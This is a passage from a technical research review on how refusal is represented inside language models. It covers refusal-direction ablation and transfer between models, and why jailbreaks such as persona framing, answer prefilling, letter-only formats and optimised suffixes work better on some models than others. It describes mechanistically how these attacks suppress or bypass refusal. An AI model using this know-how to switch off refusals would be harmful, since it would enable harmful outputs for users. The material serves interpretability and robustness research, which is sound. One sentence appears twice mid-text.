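Their other reason is that better-aligned directions didn't have larger effects. In three targets on the second base model, the carried direction had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the closest of the target's candidate directions, yet its relative rise was between 0.90 and 1.20. In three targets on the first base, the cosine was above 0.9 but the relative rise was only 0.59 to 0.79. A ceiling might explain the first group, because a model that already answers nearly everything can't answer much more even if a better-aligned direction is removed, but it doesn't explain the lower rise in the second group.

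Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can transport the donor's direction to the target, but that they haven't shown it to be the target's own. Joad and colleagues found that a model can have several directions that affect refusal, so the transported direction may act through one that the usual search doesn't select. The transport result is enough to say that the two models share a refusal control in the sense the running example needs, but not that they have the same components or that their controls respond the same way to each jailbreak.

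### What a failure at each step means

If step 1 or 2 finds no direction whose removal stops refusals, the model may spread refusal over several directions, or the researcher may have tested the wrong layer or position. When Chang and colleagues used the same layer and position for all twelve models, removal failed to double the non-refusal rate in two of them. Removal at layers and positions chosen for those two models raised the rate about fourfold. If a random direction works nearly as well as the refusal direction, the intervention is probably damaging the model, and its effect on refusal can't be interpreted.

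A low cosine in step 3 is informative only for two models built on the same base weights, where it would suggest that post-training had produced different refusal directions. If the map in step 4 fits poorly on new prompts, the later steps can't test the hypothesis, because the map may not preserve the direction. If the mismatched map in step 6 works as well as the correct one, the success in step 5 is no evidence of a correspondence between the models.

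The hardest failure to interpret is a null result in step 5, where every earlier step succeeds but removing the carried direction leaves refusal intact. This result could mean that the models have separate mechanisms, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

A target may fail the test because of the fit, even if the mechanism is shared. In the main test by Chang and colleagues, only one target failed, with a relative rise of 0.427. When they standardised the activations before fitting, that target's relative rise increased to 1.050, but another target's fell from 0.965 to 0.515, and it failed instead. The models were the same in both tests, but a researcher who had tested only one pair with one fit could have reported separate mechanisms in either case.

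The intervention may also be in the wrong place. In Zamba2, the direction carried from Llama had a large effect at the state-space output and little at the attention output. Something similar can happen between languages within one model. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the direction for Bashkir was almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30, and had almost no effect on refusals in English. But the Bashkir refusal signal peaked later, at around layers 35 to 40. The null result at layer 30 therefore doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, though the later signal is a geometric finding and doesn't prove one.

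Finally, the target model may have too little refusal behavior to control. Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harmful prompts almost perfectly from the activations of Codestral-Mamba, a code model with light safety training, but amplifying the model's own refusal direction never made it refuse while its output was still coherent. A direction carried over from another model would have been very unlikely to do better.

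If a refusal direction transferred from one model has no effect in the other, the result is more informative when the target's own direction works at the same layer and position, and when the same map successfully transfers something else, such as a harm probe. The researcher should also try several layers and more than one way of fitting the map. If the transferred direction still has no effect, separate mechanisms become more likely but remain unproven, because the correspondence between the two models might be nonlinear, or the target might have a backup mechanism that still produces refusals after the shared part is removed.

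## How one mechanism can have different weak points

Two models can share a refusal control and still fall to different attacks. An attack's success also depends on whether it works through the control, how far it moves the control, and how much movement the model tolerates. A simple model of refusal separates these factors.

Suppose a harmful request q raises a refusal signal s(q), which a researcher could measure as the request's projection onto the refusal direction. An attack a lowers the signal by an amount d(a, q), the drop. The model complies when the signal falls to its threshold θ or below:

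s(q) − d(a, q) ≤ θ

The distance between the signal without an attack and the threshold is the margin, g(q) = s(q) − θ. The attack therefore succeeds when the drop is at least as large as the margin:

d(a, q) ≥ g(q)

Suppose each attack has one fixed drop, the same for every request and in both models. If X's drop is 3 and Y's is 2, a request with a margin of 2 or less falls to both attacks. A request with a margin above 2 and up to 3 falls only to X, and one with a larger margin falls to neither. So Y can tie with X but can't beat it on any model, whatever the model's margins. This also holds if compliance is partly random, as long as it becomes more likely when the drop grows relative to the margin.

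### A reversal from the margin alone

The order of the attacks can reverse when an attack lowers the signal by different amounts on different requests. Suppose that, across ten requests, attack X lowers the signal by 3 on every one, while attack Y lowers it by 6 on four and by 0 on the other six. The drops are the same in two models, but one has a margin of 2 on every request and the other a margin of 5.

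| Requests | Drop from X | Drop from Y | Model with margin 2 | Model with margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3 | 6 | Both attacks succeed | Only Y succeeds |
| Six | 3 | 0 | Only X succeeds | Neither succeeds |
| Success rates | | | X 100%, Y 40% | X 0%, Y 40% |

X beats Y by 60 points on one model and loses to it by 40 on the other, although each attack has the same effect on the signal in both. The average drop in the signal would not explain this, because it is 3 for X and 2.4 for Y, which makes X look stronger on both models.

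The order does not reverse on any single request. On the four requests where Y has the larger drop, Y succeeds against any model that X succeeds against, and on the other six, X succeeds against any model that Y does. As long as the drops are the same for both models, X cannot be the only attack that works for a request on one model while Y is the only one that works for it on the other.

A margin that differs between the two models by the same amount on every request can't raise one attack's success rate while lowering the other's, so it can't explain every reversal. It doesn't explain the running example or the Qwen figures of Arditi and colleagues, where one attack does worse on the larger model and the other does better.

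*Understanding Jailbreak Success* provides a clearer case. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested 26 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on models including two sizes of the chat model Vicuna. According to automatic judges, forbidding the model to use the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on 83.5% of requests on Vicuna 13B and 72.7% on Vicuna 7B. Asking the model to open with words of agreement succeeded on 66.5% on Vicuna 13B and 85.5% on Vicuna 7B. If the requests are independent, the difference between the two attacks is more than four standard errors from zero on each model. A uniform difference in margin can't produce this pattern either.

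Margins that differ from request to request can reverse which attack succeeds more often. Suppose X lowers the signal by 3 on each of two requests, and Y lowers it by 6 on the first and 0 on the second. A model with margins of 7 and 2 falls only to X, on the second request. A model with margins of 5 and 4 falls only to Y, on the first. X's success rate is 50% on the first model and zero on the second, and Y's is zero on the first and 50% on the second. But the order of the attacks doesn't reverse on either request, so a researcher has to compare them request by request to rule out margins altogether.

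Detecting a reversal in which attack works better takes many responses. With 20 responses per attack, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points, so a reversal on one request is often noise. It is better to count reversals over many requests and compare the total with the number expected by chance.

The 150 models of Chang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that margins don't fully explain why models fall to different attacks. After template strength and request difficulty were removed, the correlation between twins was 0.525 higher than between same-recipe pairs, so same-recipe pairs can hardly have correlated above 0.475. If a template lowered the signal by the same amount on a given request in both models, subtracting the request's difficulty should have removed much of the difference in margins and left closer agreement than that. The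 size of the drop therefore probably differs between pretraining runs, although rates near 0% or 100% distort this kind of subtraction.

 The drops themselves therefore probably differ between pretraining runs, although rates near 0% or 100% distort this kind of subtraction.

### Different drops and bypasses

An attack can lower the signal by different amounts in two models that share a refusal mechanism. If a request has a margin of 4 in both models, an attack that lowers the signal by 5 in the small model and 2 in the large one works only on the small model. An attack with those drops reversed works only on the large one. For example, a role-play story might hide a request's purpose from only one of the models.

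An attack can also bypass the signal. The model then complies although its signal is still above the threshold, because something else favours answering. If c is the strength of this pull towards answering, the condition for compliance becomes

s(q) − d(a, q) ≤ θ + c

A pull of 3 has the same effect on the outcome as a drop of 3, so a researcher can't tell a bypass from a lowered signal by success rates alone. The researcher has to measure the signal and intervene on it.

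Assuming that a reversal is real, and not the product of unequal attempts or judge errors, the three causes predict different results.

| Cause | On single requests | Under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Different margins | The order of the attacks never reverses | Shifting one model's signal by the difference in margins makes the success rates match |
| Different drops | The order can reverse, and the order of the drops reverses with it | Giving an attacked prompt the drop it has in the other model makes the outcomes match |
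| Bypass | The order can reverse without any reversal in the drops | Restoring the signal to its level without the attack doesn't restore refusal |

In the ten-request example, one model has a margin of 5. Lowering its signal by 3 reduces the margin to 2, and the success rates become 100% and 40%, the same as in the other model.

The strength of the intervention matters when testing for a bypass. Suppose an attack leaves the signal alone and adds a pull of 4 toward compliance to a request with a margin of 2. The signal hasn't dropped, but raising it by 3 above its normal level would still make the model refuse again. So restoring refusal with a strong intervention doesn't prove that the attack worked by lowering the signal.

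### Harm and refusal as separate signals

The model above has one signal, but there may be two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that language models encode whether a request is harmful mainly at the instruction's last token, and whether to refuse mainly at the marker tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal.

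*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three classes of successful jailbreaks. The classes had different effects in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack class | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewriting by another model | Suppressed | Active |
| Request hidden in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar patterns. So two models could have different weak points if one is worse at recognising reworded harmful requests and the other's refusal signal is easier for a persona to suppress.

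The result for rewriting is hard to explain by the refusal signal alone, since the model complied while that signal was active. Both signals were also strong during the answers to persona and rewriting attacks, apparently too late to stop them. These findings are only observational. Chua and colleagues later intervened by training the models so that the two signals rise together, which cut the average attack success rate more than fourfold in both. But the training also taught refusals directly, so it doesn't isolate the effect of linking the signals.

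### What carries over from one attack to another

If different attacks work through one mechanism, undoing the effect of one attack should help against the others. To test this, Ball and colleagues computed a jailbreak vector for each type of jailbreak by averaging the difference between a model's activations on requests with the jailbreak and on the same requests without it. They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it processed previously successful jailbreaks of every type.

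On the four models most susceptible to jailbreaks, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector. Random vectors of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. Even a vector derived from optimised suffixes, which look nothing like a role-play prompt, worked against the other types of jailbreak.

This is good evidence that the attacks' effects can be reversed in the same way, but weaker evidence that the attacks share a mechanism. Most of the jailbreak vectors point partly away from harmfulness, so subtracting one makes a request look more harmful to the model. Ball and colleagues showed that adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse even harmless questions, an effect strong enough that it might also overcome a bypass.

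They then removed the harmfulness component from the vectors and repeated the test on seven models. Average success rates ranged from 7% to 58%, higher than with the full vectors but still lower than with random ones. Harmfulness mattered much more on some models than on others. Removing it raised the rate from 0% to 58% on Llama 2 13B, but only from 4.5% to 6.6% on MPT 7B. The jailbreaks must therefore share something besides lower perceived harm, at least on some models.

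Jailbreaks may still work by reducing perceived harmfulness, even though the ones that reduced it most were not the most successful. An attack with a larger average drop can succeed less often, as with the ten requests, and Ball and colleagues averaged only over successful attempts.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion using probes in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether a prompt would succeed. On attack methods included in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models. On methods left out of training, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. On two Llama models it was between 55% and 64%.

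Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that different attacks exploit different features, but acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features. A probe can rely on cues specific to the attacks it was trained on, even if a common signal exists. Accuracy also depends on the threshold above which the probe predicts success. If an attack succeeds on 5% of requests, a probe could rank every success above every failure and still have low accuracy because its threshold was set for attacks that succeed more often.

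The two studies are compatible. Ball and colleagues changed the outcome by pushing activations in a chosen direction, while Kirch and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from unmodified activations. Steering a shared mechanism could change the outcome even if attacks reach that mechanism in such different ways that the prediction fails.

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues report that, across seven attack strategies and five models, jailbreaks generally strengthen components that favour an affirmative answer and suppress those that produce refusal. This supports a common mechanism only at a coarse level, because almost any successful jailbreak must somehow shift the balance from refusing to answering.

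*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) suggests that successful attacks bypass safety features instead of suppressing them. The study traced how internal features influenced one another as the model produced an output. Jailbreak success correlated with changes in these pathways (r = 0.461, p = 0.010), but not significantly with the suppression of safety features. Those figures imply only about 30 data points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of suppression.

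### Beginning the answer for the model

When an attacker writes the start of the model's answer, the added words come after the prompt, so they can't change the prompt's activations. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) used this attack to study what happens when the representation of harm in those activations is necessarily intact.

On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a few words of agreement reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model answered had an average harm score of 0.975 on a probe at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.055 for benign requests. Anyone who measured only this signal would call the attack a bypass.

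The attack can still interfere with refusal later. Kwon added the harmfulness direction back at different points in the answer. Adding it over the first half restored refusal to 42%, about as much as adding it throughout (41%), but adding it over the second half restored refusal to only 6%, even at double strength. A fuller correction, using the average difference between the model's activations when refusing and when complying, raised refusals to 74% on new requests, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

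Kwon then cut the attention from early answer tokens back to the words the attacker had supplied. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when he removed the same amount of attention elsewhere. But the cut also reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base model, which had no safety training, while the control stayed at 64%. Much of the attack's effect thus seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue text, rather than from disabling a safety mechanism.

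That fits the formula with a separate pull, c. So does a test with a weaker version of the attack, in which the model still refused 41 of 70 requests. It was somewhat more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores, as one would expect if the pull has to outweigh the signal.

The strength of the pull may differ within a family. After the same attack, refusal rates were 3% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 5% for the 3B model and 24% for the 7B model, although the harm probe separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly in all three. The margin of separation could still be larger in the 7B model, and that could also explain its resistance.

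Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied an attack that places an agreeing phrase just after the user's message, where the model treats it as its own. On Llama 2 7B, moving the phrase there from inside the message raised the success rate from zero to between 16% and 58% on three sets of requests. Switching off attention heads that supported safety made the attack more successful, while switching off heads that supported continuation made it less so. The safety heads behaved differently in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, so different models may resist the same attack differently.

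### Asking for a single letter

The format of an answer can also keep a refusal from forming. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each in an open-ended form and as multiple choice with an instruction to reply with only a letter. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused some of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones.

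Open-ended questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction at layer 11. The same questions in multiple-choice form had a similarity of about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of benign prompts. The instruction to answer with a letter caused the drop. Adding it reduced the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05, while only describing the task as multiple choice preserved much of that probability.

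Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This shows that choosing a letter competes somewhat with refusing, but most of the refusal didn't return. These heads also can't explain the weak signal at layer 11, because they lie in layers 24 to 31 and information moves forward through the layers. The format may therefore weaken the signal early and add competition from the answer letters later.

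In Qwen, switching off the corresponding heads didn't restore refusal, and the differences along the refusal direction were small and noisy. The same instruction suppressed refusal in both models, but an intervention that partly restored refusal in one failed in the other. These models come from different families, so we can't infer from them how often this happens between models of the same family.

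### One mechanism or several

This evidence may mean that several routes lead to a single mechanism. Personas, rewritten requests and suffixes affect different earlier steps, but all of them weaken refusal. The jailbreak vectors support this reading, as does the fact that Kwon restored refusal after an attack that did not change the prompt.

On the other reading, "refusal mechanism" is one name for several processes: recognising harm, deciding to refuse, and keeping to that decision while generating the answer. The rewriting attacks that succeeded while the refusal signal was active support this view, as do the probes that failed on new attack methods. If these processes can fail separately, two models may share one of them and differ in another.

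The disagreement is partly about where to draw the mechanism's boundary. The general tendency to continue text also exists in base models, so it makes little sense to count it as part of refusal, even though it affects whether an attack works. Harm recognition is harder to exclude, because the refusal control can't stop a request without a signal from it.

Restoring the refusal signal to its normal level, and no higher, during each attack would test the readings where their predictions differ. If refusal returns under every attack, the attacks reach one control by different routes. If it returns under attack X but not under attack Y, Y depends on something outside that control. The studies of routes above don't make this comparison on two models of one family. For now, the evidence best supports a shared control that attacks can either weaken or outweigh, which is enough to give two related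 models different weak points.

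## How much of the difference the shared mechanism accounts for

Removing a refusal direction can show that two models both depend on it, but it doesn't explain why different jailbreaks work on them. Similarly, if cutting the power silences every smoke alarm in a house, they all depend on it, but that doesn't explain why toast sets off one and a shower sets off another.

Ablation is a poor way to study differences between models because it pushes them all to the same extreme. After Chang and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction, their twelve models refused almost no jailbreak prompts, regardless of what had made them differ before.

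Correlations between projection and vulnerability also don't show how much of the difference the shared mechanism accounts for. In all twelve models, prompts with higher projections got past the model less often, with noise-corrected correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. Two models could both show this pattern even if the projection tracked only what they have in common, such as how blunt a request is. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.94, between the average projection in each operational state and the attack success rate in that state. But the paper doesn't claim that the direction plays a causal role, since something else that changes with the state could affect both.

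The shared mechanism can explain a difference between two models only if their projections differ on the prompts where their behaviour differs, and changing the projections changes the behaviour. Chang and colleagues tested both conditions.

### Whether the differences go together

Let p be a prompt's projection in a model and v the model's vulnerability to it. For models A and B, Chang and colleagues computed

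link = −corr(p_A − p_B, v_A − v_B)

across all the jailbreak prompts, and corrected it for noise in both differences. Subtracting one model's values from the other's removes what they share, since a prompt that breaks both equally contributes a vulnerability difference of zero.

Suppose A's projection is 2 higher than B's on a role-play prompt, 2 lower on a suffix prompt, and equal on a third. If A answers the role-play prompt 30 percentage points less often than B, the suffix prompt 30 points more often, and the third equally often, the link is 1. If the differences in vulnerability had no linear relation to the differences in projection, the link would be 0.

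The result depends heavily on where in the network one measures the projection. At the layer and position that the usual search selects for each model, the link between same-recipe models was only 0.102, even though removing the direction found there had greatly reduced refusals in every model. This low figure may be partly an artefact of the search, which often picks different token positions in the two models. At the same place in every model, layer 11 and the second-to-last token, the link was 0.362.

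Chang and colleagues then measured the link at every layer and marker position in the twelve models. It was highest at the last token before the answer, where it was between 0.58 and 0.62 from layer 11 onwards. Choosing the best of 112 places after seeing the results can inflate an estimate, so they settled on layer 13 at the last token before testing 72 new same-recipe pairs from the other 24 data recipes. In these pairs the link was 0.575 (95% interval 0.569 to 0.581), compared with 0.306 at layer 11. The layer 13 link was at least 0.5 in 21 of the 24 recipes.

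The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a linear relation accounts for, so the correlation of 0.575 at layer 13 means that differences in projection account for about a third of the variance in how two models' vulnerabilities differ from prompt to prompt. At the sites from the usual search, they account for about 1%, so a site that works well for switching refusal off can explain little about why two models differ. The usual search could not have found layer 13, because it discards the last layers.

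Two runs can also differ greatly in an internal signal that has little to do with which jailbreaks work on them. At the eight places where same-recipe models' projections agreed least, relative to twins', the link to which jailbreaks worked was at most 0.08.

Layer 13 is near the end of a 16-layer network, so its projection might only be an early reading of a decision the model has already made. To test this, Chang and colleagues scored how strongly the model already favoured words that open a refusal. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's activations. The score's own link was 0.349, and controlling for it lowered the projection's link only from 0.575 to 0.528. The projection therefore carries information that the score misses. However, the score covers only the start of the answer, and a decision could already be present in a form it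 doesn't measure.

The link is also weaker in smaller models. In models with 300 million parameters, it was 0.492 at the same layer. Models with 150 million parameters have only 12 layers, and their link at the last token peaked at 0.34 in the final layer. The strength of the link in models of the size people normally use is unknown.

### Giving one model the other's projections

Such a link is a correlation. To test whether the projections have a causal effect, Chang and colleagues edited one model (the recipient) so that its projection on each prompt matched that of another (the donor). The two models had the same recipe and post-training seed.

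Raw projections in two networks are on different scales, so the edit uses standardised ones. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a prompt's projection lies above or below the model's average, and σ the size of one standard deviation in the recipient. The edit adds

σ(z_donor − z_recipient)

along the recipient's own refusal direction. If a prompt lies 1.0 standard deviation above average in the recipient and 0.2 below average in the donor, the edit pushes the activation 1.2 standard deviations towards compliance. The donor supplies only one number per prompt. Its direction never enters the recipient, so the experiment needs no rotation between the two activation spaces, unlike the transfer tests described earlier.

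The edit acts on the input to layer 13, at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the answer. A trial on one model confirmed that changing the projection at this layer changes refusal gradually. Lowering the projection by two standard deviations on every prompt raised the average non-refusal rate from 0.484 to 0.741, and raising it by the same amount cut the rate to 0.214. The differences in projection between donor and recipient were mostly much smaller than these shifts, with a standard deviation across prompts of 0.59 to 0.88.

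The measure of success is closure, the share of the gap between two models' vulnerability profiles that the edit removes. If M is the recipient, M′ the edited recipient and O the donor, it is

closure = [r(M′, O) − r(M, O)] / [r(M, twin) − r(M, O)]

where each r is a noise-corrected correlation between two profiles, and "twin" is the recipient's twin. A closure of 0 means that the edit brought the recipient no closer to the donor. A closure of 1 means that the edited recipient agrees with the donor as closely as it did with its own twin.

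Suppose, using rounded values, that the recipient's correlation with the donor is 0.82 before the edit and 0.90 after it, and that its correlation with its twin is 0.984. The edit raises the correlation with the donor by 0.08 out of a possible 0.164 (0.984 − 0.82), so the closure is about 0.49.

Chang and colleagues ran the experiment on three pairs, predicted a similar result for nine more, and then tested those. Some of the nine reversed the roles of donor and recipient, and the others used models with different post-training seeds. The average closure was 0.483 in the original three pairs, 0.495 in the nine, and 0.492 over all twelve (95% interval 0.469 to 0.515). Single pairs ranged from 0.395 to 0.622. The interval reflects only the choice of prompts, so it is too narrow to predict results for new pairs of models.

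They ran the controls on the original three pairs.

| Values given to the recipient | Average closure |
|---|---|
| The donor's, at layer 13, last token | 0.483 |
| The donor's, but assigned to the wrong prompts | −1.229 |
| Those of the donor's twin | 0.498 |
| The donor's, at layer 11, second-to-last token | 0.029 |
| None | −0.020 |

Shuffling the donor's values among the prompts preserves their overall distribution but makes the recipient much less like the donor. In the rounded example, a closure of −1.229 would lower the correlation from 0.82 to about 0.62. Success therefore depends on giving each prompt its own value, not just on disturbing the recipient by a similar amount. Values from the donor's twin worked equally well, which suggests that the values reflect the pretraining run the two models share rather than an accident of one model's post-training.

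The closure at layer 11 averaged close to zero, with individual pairs ranging from −0.284 to 0.228. Yet removing the direction found at that layer had greatly weakened refusal in most of the twelve models. This is the clearest example of how controlling refusal differs from explaining a difference in refusal.

The edit changed which prompts the recipient failed to refuse, but it moved the recipient's average non-refusal rate by at most 0.014, because standardising sets both models' average projection to zero. The experiment therefore can't measure the effect of a margin that is larger in one model by the same amount on every prompt. It also can't separate request-specific margins from differences in how far an attack lowers the signal, because the projection of an attacked prompt reflects both.

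### What the other half could be

In the original three pairs, the edited recipient's profile correlated at 0.891 to 0.904 with the donor's, but at 0.925 to 0.955 with its own profile before the edit. It could have stayed closer to its old profile because of other parts of the refusal mechanism, something outside that mechanism, or the measurement.

Other parts of the refusal mechanism may well explain the remaining difference, since the edit changes only one number at one layer. If refusal depends on several directions, as some of the work described earlier suggests, the recipient keeps its own values on the directions that weren't edited. The edit also uses the donor's value at the end of the prompt and applies the same push throughout the answer, while the donor's own signal may rise or fall during the answer. The two models could also respond differently to the same signal, for example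 if one starts refusing at half a standard deviation above its average and the other at one standard deviation above.

Other differences may have nothing to do with refusal. A model's tendency to continue an agreeable opening, or its ability to decode a disguised request, can affect whether an attack succeeds without changing the projection.

Chang and colleagues also computed a harm direction at the last token of the instruction. Its link with differences in vulnerability was at most 0.14 in size, but this doesn't rule out the recognition of harm as a cause, because the direction turned out to measure something else. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, the identity of the final token explained almost all the variation in the direction's projections. Of the instructions used to compute it, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction probably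 reflected punctuation. Whether the two models recognise harm differently is still an open question.

Some of the remaining gap may also be due to measurement error. Twins give nearly identical answers, so the judge will tend to make the same mistakes on both, which can raise their correlation. Changing the recipient's projections would not remove that part of the gap.

Closure measures how far one intervention moves one model's profile. It doesn't divide the difference among causes, so a closure of 0.5 wouldn't mean that refusal causes half of the difference and other things cause the rest. Suppose a role-play prompt hides its purpose from one model, this lowers the projection, and the low projection lets the model answer. Restoring the model's recognition of the prompt would remove the difference, and so would resetting the projection. Both interventions could have a closure of 1 because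 they act on two steps of the same causal process. If closures were treated as shares of the difference, these two would add up to 2.

Whether the edit closes half the gap also depends on the scale. The average squared difference between two standardised profiles is 2(1 − r), so correlations of 0.82, 0.90 and 0.984 correspond to squared differences of 0.36, 0.20 and 0.032, and the edit again closes 49% of the gap. Taking square roots gives ordinary distances of about 0.60, 0.45 and 0.18, and on that scale the edit closes only 36%.

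The evidence so far comes from one data recipe at one billion parameters. Closure also summarises the whole profile rather than the ranking of attacks. In the running example, giving the small model the large one's projections could bring their profiles much closer while attack X remains the most effective on the small model.

### Similar representations as a rival explanation

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer a different account that does not refer to refusal. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, they argue that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text in general, so two models with similar representations should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

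The similarity score is based on 10,000 harmless instructions. Each instruction's neighbours in a model are the 100 other instructions whose activations are closest to its own. The score is the number of neighbour relations that appear in both models, divided by the number that appear in either. If 50 of every 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the score is 50/150, or one third. The score doesn't change if one model's activation space is rotated, and the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

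Angell and colleagues compared 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses per prompt from each model. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. For each pair of models, they tested how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other.

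No pair with very similar representations had poor transfer of jailbreaks. Transfer varied widely among pairs with low similarity, and some of those pairs shared many weaknesses. High similarity therefore looks more like a sufficient condition for transfer than a necessary one. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, all the pairs come from the same 20 models, so they are far from independent.

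To test for a causal effect, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair (the student) on the other's (the teacher's) answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training, and used none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. Suffixes optimised on the trained student also worked better on the teacher than suffixes optimised on the original student.

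The teacher and the set of jailbreaks stayed the same, so better transfer means that a different selection of prompts was strong on the student after training, and that these prompts were better at breaking the teacher. The student's weak points probably became more like the teacher's, as the account predicts. But training could also have made the student harder to jailbreak overall, leaving fewer strong prompts, which might have been ones that break most models. Training the same student on a third model's answers would help distinguish these explanations.

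Similarity may also explain little within a family. In a control experiment, distilling a larger Llama model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity. Angell and colleagues expected this, since small models are often distilled from larger ones or trained on the same data. If a family's small and large models already have similar representations, the account predicts they will share most of their strong jailbreaks, and something else must explain why they don't share the best one.

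### Rivals or successive stages

The two accounts can describe successive stages of one process. A model first builds a representation of the prompt, and that representation determines how far the prompt lies along the refusal direction. If two models represent a role-play prompt similarly, its projection onto the refusal direction will probably be similar in both, and so will their responses.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, offer some support for the later stage. They optimised 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and asked what predicted whether a suffix made for one request would work on another. Suffixes transferred better to requests that already had a low projection onto the refusal direction, and those that transferred best pushed activations strongly away from refusal. Movement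 at right angles to the refusal direction, which a transplant of projections would miss, mattered less, and how much it mattered depended on the model.

Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted transfer only weakly, explaining at most 4.8% of the variance. Angell and colleagues compared models with each other, not requests within one model, so this isn't evidence against them. It is harder for them to explain why suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference alone, but a larger refusal margin in the Llama model could.

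The accounts would compete if similar representations led to shared weaknesses without involving refusal. This is quite possible in Angell and colleagues' data, because their judge gives credit only for useful harmful content, and several of their strategies disguise or encode the request. A model that can't understand such a request fails to help whether or not it would have refused. Two models with similar representations may therefore share weaknesses just because they can understand the same disguised requests. Chang and colleagues' profiles count any non-refusal, so they depend less on this ability.

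A relatively easy first test could use the models Chang and colleagues released. One could compute the neighbour score for every same-recipe pair and check whether more similar pairs also have more similar vulnerability profiles. If they do, but the relation disappears after controlling for how closely the two models' projections agree, similarity probably affects vulnerability through refusal.

A stronger test would combine the two interventions. A researcher would distil a student on a teacher's harmless answers, then reset the student's projection on each jailbreak prompt to its value before distillation. Suppose distillation raises the correlation between the student's and the teacher's profiles from 0.60 to 0.72. If the reset brings it back to 0.60, the new representations made the models more alike by changing the refusal signal, and the two accounts describe stages of one process.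 If it stays at 0.72, the representations made the models more alike in some other way. If it falls to 0.66, the reset undoes half of the gain. The researcher would first have to check that transplanting projections at the chosen layer changes the student's profile at all, since a reset at layer 11, for example, might do nothing even if the refusal signal were responsible.

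## How to design the comparison and word its result

A study comparing a small and a large model from one family needs to test whether different attacks work best on each, whether the models share a refusal mechanism, and whether that mechanism explains why the most effective attacks differ. One experiment can address all three questions if the researcher makes the main design choices before seeing any results and runs every attack on both models, with and without interventions on the mechanism.

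### What to settle in advance

The table gives one possible plan. Its numbers are reasonable starting points, not standards.

| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten attacks, each with a fixed version of its code |
| Effort | For each attack, the same number of tuning runs and of tries per request on both models |
| Requests | 400 requests that both models should refuse, in two random halves |
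| Choosing X and Y | X is the best attack on the small model in the first half, and Y the best on the large one |
| Main measure | The change in X's lead over Y between the models, in the second half only |
| Judge | One automatic judge; two people also label 100 responses for each combination of X or Y and model |
| Layer and position | A rule for finding them in each model, using only the first half |
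| Reference pairs | Two post-trainings of one base model with different seeds; the small model and one of similar size from another family |
| Thresholds | The results that will count as a reversal, a transfer and an explanation |

The plan picks X and Y on one half of the requests and compares them on the other half, because an attack that comes first partly by luck loses that advantage on new requests. Chang and colleagues instead split each model's responses, which guards against lucky responses but not against a lucky choice of requests, since both halves contain the same requests. If the same attack comes first on both models, there is no difference in best attack to explain, and the researcher should report that instead of looking for another pair of attacks.

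The plan fixes a rule for choosing the layer because the two models may differ in depth. Layer 13, for example, doesn't exist in Chang and colleagues' smallest models. A suitable rule would be to choose, separately for each model, the layer where projections at the last token best predict which attacked requests the model answers. This rule doesn't involve comparing the two models, so it can't select a layer just because they differ there in the way the researcher hopes.

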